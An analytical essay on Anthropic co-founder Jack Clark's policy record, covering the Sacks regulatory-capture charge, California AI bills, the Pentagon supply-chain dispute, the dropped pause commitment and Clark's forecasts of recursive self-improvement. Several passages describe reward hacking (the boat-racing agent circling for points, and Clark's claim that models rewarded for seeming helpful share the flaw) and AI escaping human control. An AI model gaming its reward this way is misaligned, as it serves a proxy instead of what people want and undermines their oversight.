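On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X to an essay by Clark about his fears of AI. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes Sacks accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

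The theory behind the charge is serious. Frightened legislators pass rules that cost money to follow. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for lawyers and testers, but a new rival may not be able to. Anthropic had described this mechanism in its own testing proposal.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. Amodei answered a week later with a longer statement that aligned the company with Vice President JD Vance's views on AI. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) also reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company. Amodei's best argument concerned startups. He said Anthropic had proposed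 an early version of the exemption in SB 53 that spares companies with annual revenue below $500 million from most of the bill's duties.

The exemption largely refutes Sacks's claim about startups, at least for the laws Anthropic backed in California. SB 1047 also applied only to very expensive models. The opposition to SB 53 is further evidence against the claim. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and other groups partly backed by big technology firms opposed the bill or demanded changes, though large established companies tend to welcome rules that keep newcomers out.

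Anthropic did gain from SB 53, however. When Amodei explained the endorsement, he said the company already did what the bill required and other large companies could do the same. The law therefore required little new of Anthropic and more of rivals that had published less. Chip controls also help Anthropic, because Nvidia bears most of the lost sales, while Chinese laboratories whose models compete with Claude get fewer chips. Neither fact proves bad faith, because a company that sincerely believed in a precaution and one seeking an advantage would both adopt it first and then ask for a law.

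Anthropic can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, but under SB 53 it now breaks the law if it publishes no safety framework or lies about following one. It has been less willing to let a government intervene before anything goes wrong. On this point, critics who want stricter rules make the opposite complaint to Sacks's, accusing Anthropic of gutting SB 1047 by removing its regulator and postponing enforcement until after a disaster.

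That complaint is partly right. Anthropic would have let the state act early against an imminent catastrophe or a dishonest plan, but not against an honest plan that was inadequate. In 2024 it insisted that the science was too young for prescriptive enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with its call a year earlier for compulsory outside testing before release. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the worst cases, since no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed very many people.

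Anthropic's defenders reply that the original bill could not have become law and that a weaker one might have. Newsom vetoed the weaker bill, citing its focus on large models. Anthropic had supported that focus and had wanted the state to be able to narrow it further. Its amendments therefore did not address Newsom's stated objection, though they may have reduced other opposition.

### The Pentagon dispute

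Military customers posed a different problem, because Anthropic was now setting rules for a government. In its July 2024 letter, it had asked California to exempt authorised military operations from SB 1047, arguing that such questions belonged at the federal level. In 2025, Congressman Seth Moulton asked Clark which international norms on military AI should be non-negotiable. Clark began his answer in *Questions for the Record* (2025) by stating the belief that "the most powerful technologies carry the greatest responsibility".

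By then the US military was using Claude. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws the following account from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on February 26, arguing that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

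On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

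The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the parallel designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unsettled contract could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

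Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Lin's ruling for Anthropic, made under a different law, remained in force after the company's September loss.

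The refusal lost Anthropic a major customer, which is hard to explain as a strategy for capturing regulators. It is also in some tension with Clark's speech to the Security Council, where he said that private companies should not decide alone how the world uses AI. Hegseth could similarly argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide what the military may lawfully do. But Anthropic was declining to sell a particular service, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without blacklisting Anthropic.

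Amodei did most of the public arguing. Clark handed the policy work to Heck within days of the lawsuit. At a Semafor conference in April 2026, Clark called the quarrel a narrow contracting dispute and said Anthropic would keep briefing the government on its new models.

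## Clark's case for building a technology he calls dangerous

Clark has told audiences that AI could kill everyone on Earth, and he helps run a company that builds some of the most capable models in existence. Anthropic's justification comes down to four steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. Researchers need the most capable models to learn how to make such AI safe.
3. A company that builds those models can set norms for its rivals and tell governments what to expect.
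4. A cautious company should therefore be among the builders.

### Who makes which part of the argument

Clark has argued mostly for premise 1, that powerful AI is coming anyway. In "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a speech printed in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025), he said he could see no technical obstacle ahead as long as people keep giving the technology the resources it needs. He treated that condition as practically met, because the leading companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on infrastructure for training AI that year and he expected them to spend hundreds of billions the next. In a lecture at Oxford, printed in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he added that companies in several countries are competing to build powerful AI.

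Premise 2, that safety research needs frontier models, is more Anthropic's argument than Clark's. The company argued for it in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), saying that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Clark makes a narrower argument in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), where he and Marina Favaro write that public tests cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

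On premise 3, Clark makes the case for informing governments, which has been his job in one form or another since he was at OpenAI, while Amodei makes the case for setting norms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls it "a no-brainer" for companies to take voluntary precautions and encourage others to follow. He adds that governments will have to act too, but as lightly as they can, because regulation often backfires.

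Anthropic states the conclusion most plainly in the constitution it wrote for Claude in January 2026, where it calls its position a calculated bet. In his own lectures, Clark relies on a different reason, which the four steps leave out. At Oxford he called building AI "one of the best ways that we as a species can advance ourselves". That belief is a reason to build AI even if nobody else would, so his case does not depend entirely on the claim that others will build it anyway.

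### The promise to stop

Anthropic entered the AI race in order to be careful, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was meant to keep it from behaving like its competitors. The policy sorted models into levels, loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level listed abilities that would make a model more dangerous, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, and the safeguards Anthropic must then have in place. Anthropic promised to pause if a model became that capable before the safeguards were ready, whether or not its rivals paused too.

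In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment, which could have forced it to stop while others carried on. The new version of the policy separates the precautions Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take together, and relies more on published reports about risk. The company still tests its models and sets thresholds.

### From disclosure to a brake

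Clark's public warnings grew sharper over the same period. At the start of 2025 he promised that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about how fast AI was moving. That April, writing about Google DeepMind, he mocked how calmly AI companies discuss the dangers of their own technology. He imagined Ford admitting that one of its cars "might decide to just start running over crowds of people" and calling this a long-term research challenge. The joke, quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, applies equally well to Anthropic.

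Clark gave "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" as a talk at a conference in Berkeley that autumn. David Sacks made his charge of regulatory capture in response to this essay. In it, Clark recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child and turning on the light to find a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". His evidence was that Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as if it knew it was a tool. He said his argument did not depend on whether AI is conscious, because behaviour that nobody can fully explain or predict is worrying in either case.

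His other example is stronger because it doesn't depend on thinking of AI as a creature. In 2016, at OpenAI, he and Amodei described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points. It learned to score more by endlessly circling the same few targets, crashing and catching fire, and it never finished the course. Clark argued that a language model trained with rewards for seeming helpful has the same flaw, since the reward only roughly matches what people want.

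Clark's proposed remedy was modest by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and the general public, and he urged people to demand data on whatever worried them, such as jobs, children's mental health or misbehaving models. "Force us to share economic data," he said. All of these demands were for information, and none would have slowed any company down.

By May 2026, Clark was estimating when recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, might arrive and how likely it was. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put the chance that a frontier model could do this without human help at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. He argued mainly from public test results. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, the best score had risen from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Models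 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person about 12 hours, up from 30 seconds in 2022. They could also rerun the experiments in published papers and speed up the training of small language models.

In the essay, Clark mainly argues that AI can go a long way towards automating its own development without being very creative, because most progress, in his account, comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He conceded that models had yet to produce a transformative idea, which is why he gave 2027 lower odds. By his own figures, AI agents also lagged behind human researchers at improving small language models. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, while the versions that human researchers had made scored 51%. If no such automation happens by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a basic deficiency.

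He also explained why this kind of progress frightens him. If a method for keeping AI systems safe works 99.9% of the time and each system builds the next, the method would be about 95% reliable after 50 generations and about 61% reliable after 500. These figures hold only if errors accumulate and no generation repairs the faults of the last, so they illustrate the danger without predicting it.

Two weeks later he gave the Cosmos lecture at Oxford and offered a longer timetable. HAI Lab's *Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended.

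| By | What Clark expects |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is good enough at biology to matter both for science and for bioweapon risks |
| April 2027 | People and an AI system make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize |
| November 2027 | Companies run by AI alone earn tens of millions of dollars |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots do useful work alongside tradespeople |
| December 2028 | AI systems can design their own successors |

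The second prediction can't be proved wrong for a long time, because Nobel committees often take decades to make an award. The last prediction gives the same date as Clark's essay but omits the odds, so it sounds more certain than the 60% he gave that same month.

The lecture also contained his bleakest statement of the risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* quotes him on plausible scenarios with "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet". He then said that an orderly slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, but that without worldwide coordination the world was stuck with a race, which he called "not an ideal situation".

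In June he proposed doing something about it in an Anthropic essay written with Favaro, which used internal data to argue that the company was already partway to self-improvement. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Clark and Favaro warned that lines of code exaggerate the real gain. They also tested Claude's judgment on 129 occasions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude, up from 51% five months earlier. Deciding what to work on was still largely a human skill, however. According to a footnote, on 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

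Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. They wrote that Anthropic would expect to take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to agree, and they would need rules on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be harder than it was for nuclear missiles, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Clark put the point more simply on the BBC's The Interview, in the episode *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), saying that the industry has "a gas pedal" but no "brake pedal".

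In September 2026 Clark told NPR that slowing AI was a "collective action problem", meaning that everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason to carry on alone. This was a significant change from the Berkeley speech, in which he said powerful AI was coming because nothing technical stood in its way. He now said it was coming because companies and governments had not agreed to stop it. On this view, its arrival depends on decisions by people, including those at Anthropic, and agreements can change those decisions.

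### The Bangkok lecture

In October, Clark made the argument on a panel at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might leave the track and hit people. Clark replied that it was worse, "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars", according to Kurtenbach's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026). He added that governments regulate his children's toys more than the superintelligence he works on, and that companies must not make these decisions alone. Until common rules exist, he wanted developers to pace their work and share ways of containing the risks, according to EFE's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026).

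The next day, October 17, he gave the IMF's Per Jacobsson Lecture to several hundred officials. "The singularity is here," he told them, according to the text he later published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He took the word from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who used it in 1993 for the point when intelligence greater than ours drives progress and people can no longer keep up. As evidence, Clark said that AI had begun to work at the edge of human knowledge. He said it had contributed core insights to solutions of famous mathematical problems, researchers had used it to design viruses from scratch, and it could increasingly run laboratory equipment by itself.

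These achievements are real, but they suggest something weaker than Vinge's claim: science is speeding up while people still choose most of the problems. In May Clark gave automated AI research only a 30% chance of arriving by 2027, and he does not say in the Bangkok text whether he has since raised that estimate. He also told the officials that AI remained under human control for now, with only "a few short years" left to build safeguards, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). He called for strict international rules and for the closest human oversight in biology.

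His economic expectations had moved even further. In the spring of 2025 he predicted growth of 3% to 5% and rejected figures of 20% to 30%, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. In Bangkok he cited an internal Anthropic model in which AI raises American output by nearly half by 2030, to $44 trillion, which would take growth of about 10% a year. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reports that the forecast came from one of several company models, and Clark said it assumed continued technical progress, so it is better read as a scenario than as his central estimate.

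He spent most of the lecture on benefits and promised to write more about the dangers later. In a preface for his newsletter's readers, he called himself a narrator of AI's progress, one of the people causing it and a translator between communities. He said he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability".

### Objections to Anthropic's place in the race

Clark's critics are concerned with culpability, and many of them begin with speed. If Anthropic's work makes powerful AI arrive sooner, then premise 1, that it is coming whoever builds it, omits the company's important role in deciding when. Anthropic's own disclosures support this. As Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193*, the company warned investors in its filing for the stock-market listing that it "may imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026),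 in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, trace that autumn's fear of catastrophe to a report suggesting that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's development work. Anthropic's commercial success also intensifies the race by paying for larger models and pushing rivals to respond. The Ringer (2026) put the company's annual recurring revenue at nearly $20 billion in March, up from $9 billion in December.

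On November 18 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers want AI to develop faster, so the list is better evidence of wide distrust than of agreement on a remedy.

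Clark had already replied to this in the June essay, published months earlier. He and Favaro wrote that one laboratory pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a fair answer to people who want Anthropic to shut down, but it does little to explain why the company has to lead. A company could stay some months behind the best models, adding less pressure to the race, and still do useful safety research and inform governments. Clark does not discuss that possibility in the Oxford lecture or the June essay, and at Oxford he said with some pride that Anthropic was using Claude "aggressively" to change how it works.

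Other critics doubt the danger itself. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, disputes that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that is right, much of the reason for a special, cautious builder disappears, and so does the reason for a pause. Clark partly allows for this. He and Favaro describe a future in which progress stalls for lack of new ideas, chips or electricity, but they consider it unlikely because none of their measurements has yet levelled off.

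The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy weakens the conclusion that a *cautious* company should be among the builders, because it removed the clearest test of caution. It also weakens premise 3, on setting norms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies after Anthropic did, which was the best evidence that rivals would copy good behaviour. Anthropic has since withdrawn its strongest promise, which gives other companies less reason to keep theirs.

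Clark's argument that stopping alone achieves little could be used to defend the change. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise, and presumably thought the promise had some value. Clark does not explain in these essays why it became less valuable. The June offer to pause if others verifiably do the same does not replace it, because Clark himself says there is no way to verify a pause. Anthropic has not entirely stopped acting alone. In a December essay, Amodei set out what he wants from AI legislation and listed steps the company had taken unilaterally, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*.

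Some of the criticism comes from people who have worked at the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that the industry understands the risks and is going ahead anyway, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). This too challenges the word "cautious", and Clark does not really dispute the description. His phrase about collective action explains why companies that see a danger might continue, but it does not settle Coxon's point that they are still responsible for continuing.

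Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, went further on October 8 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His appeal calls premise 2 into question, because the case for staying depends on safety researchers achieving more inside these companies than outside them. Clark can answer that insiders see evidence nobody else has. But in his policy work, he spent years asking governments to arrange third-party testing, which assumes that outsiders can study frontier models without building them. If governments gave outsiders enough access, premise 2 would justify much less of what Anthropic does.

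### His stake in the company

Forbes estimated Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026, when he entered its list of the 400 richest Americans, according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). Two months later Anthropic's shares began trading. Clark's profits don't make any of the four steps false, but they affect how far others should rely on his judgment, especially under premise 3, where governments are supposed to learn about AI from the companies that sell it.

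Sceptics have long suspected that the warnings are marketing, since buyers may be drawn to a product that might transform the world. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the June call for a pause came as Anthropic was preparing to go public. Willison wrote in 2025 that he tends to ignore dramatic predictions from laboratories that are raising money and lobbying, but that Clark's newsletter made him take Clark more seriously.

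Marketing is not a full explanation, though. Telling investors and finance ministers that your product may escape human control is not an obvious way to raise a share price, and a pause would cost Clark a great deal. Amodei has also written that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But the pause Clark supports depends on an international agreement that he expects to be very hard to reach, so for now supporting it costs him little. Anthropic's promise to stop alone could have been expensive, and the company withdrew it nine months before selling shares to the public. In his preface to the Bangkok lecture, Clark discusses culpability but does not mention his shares.
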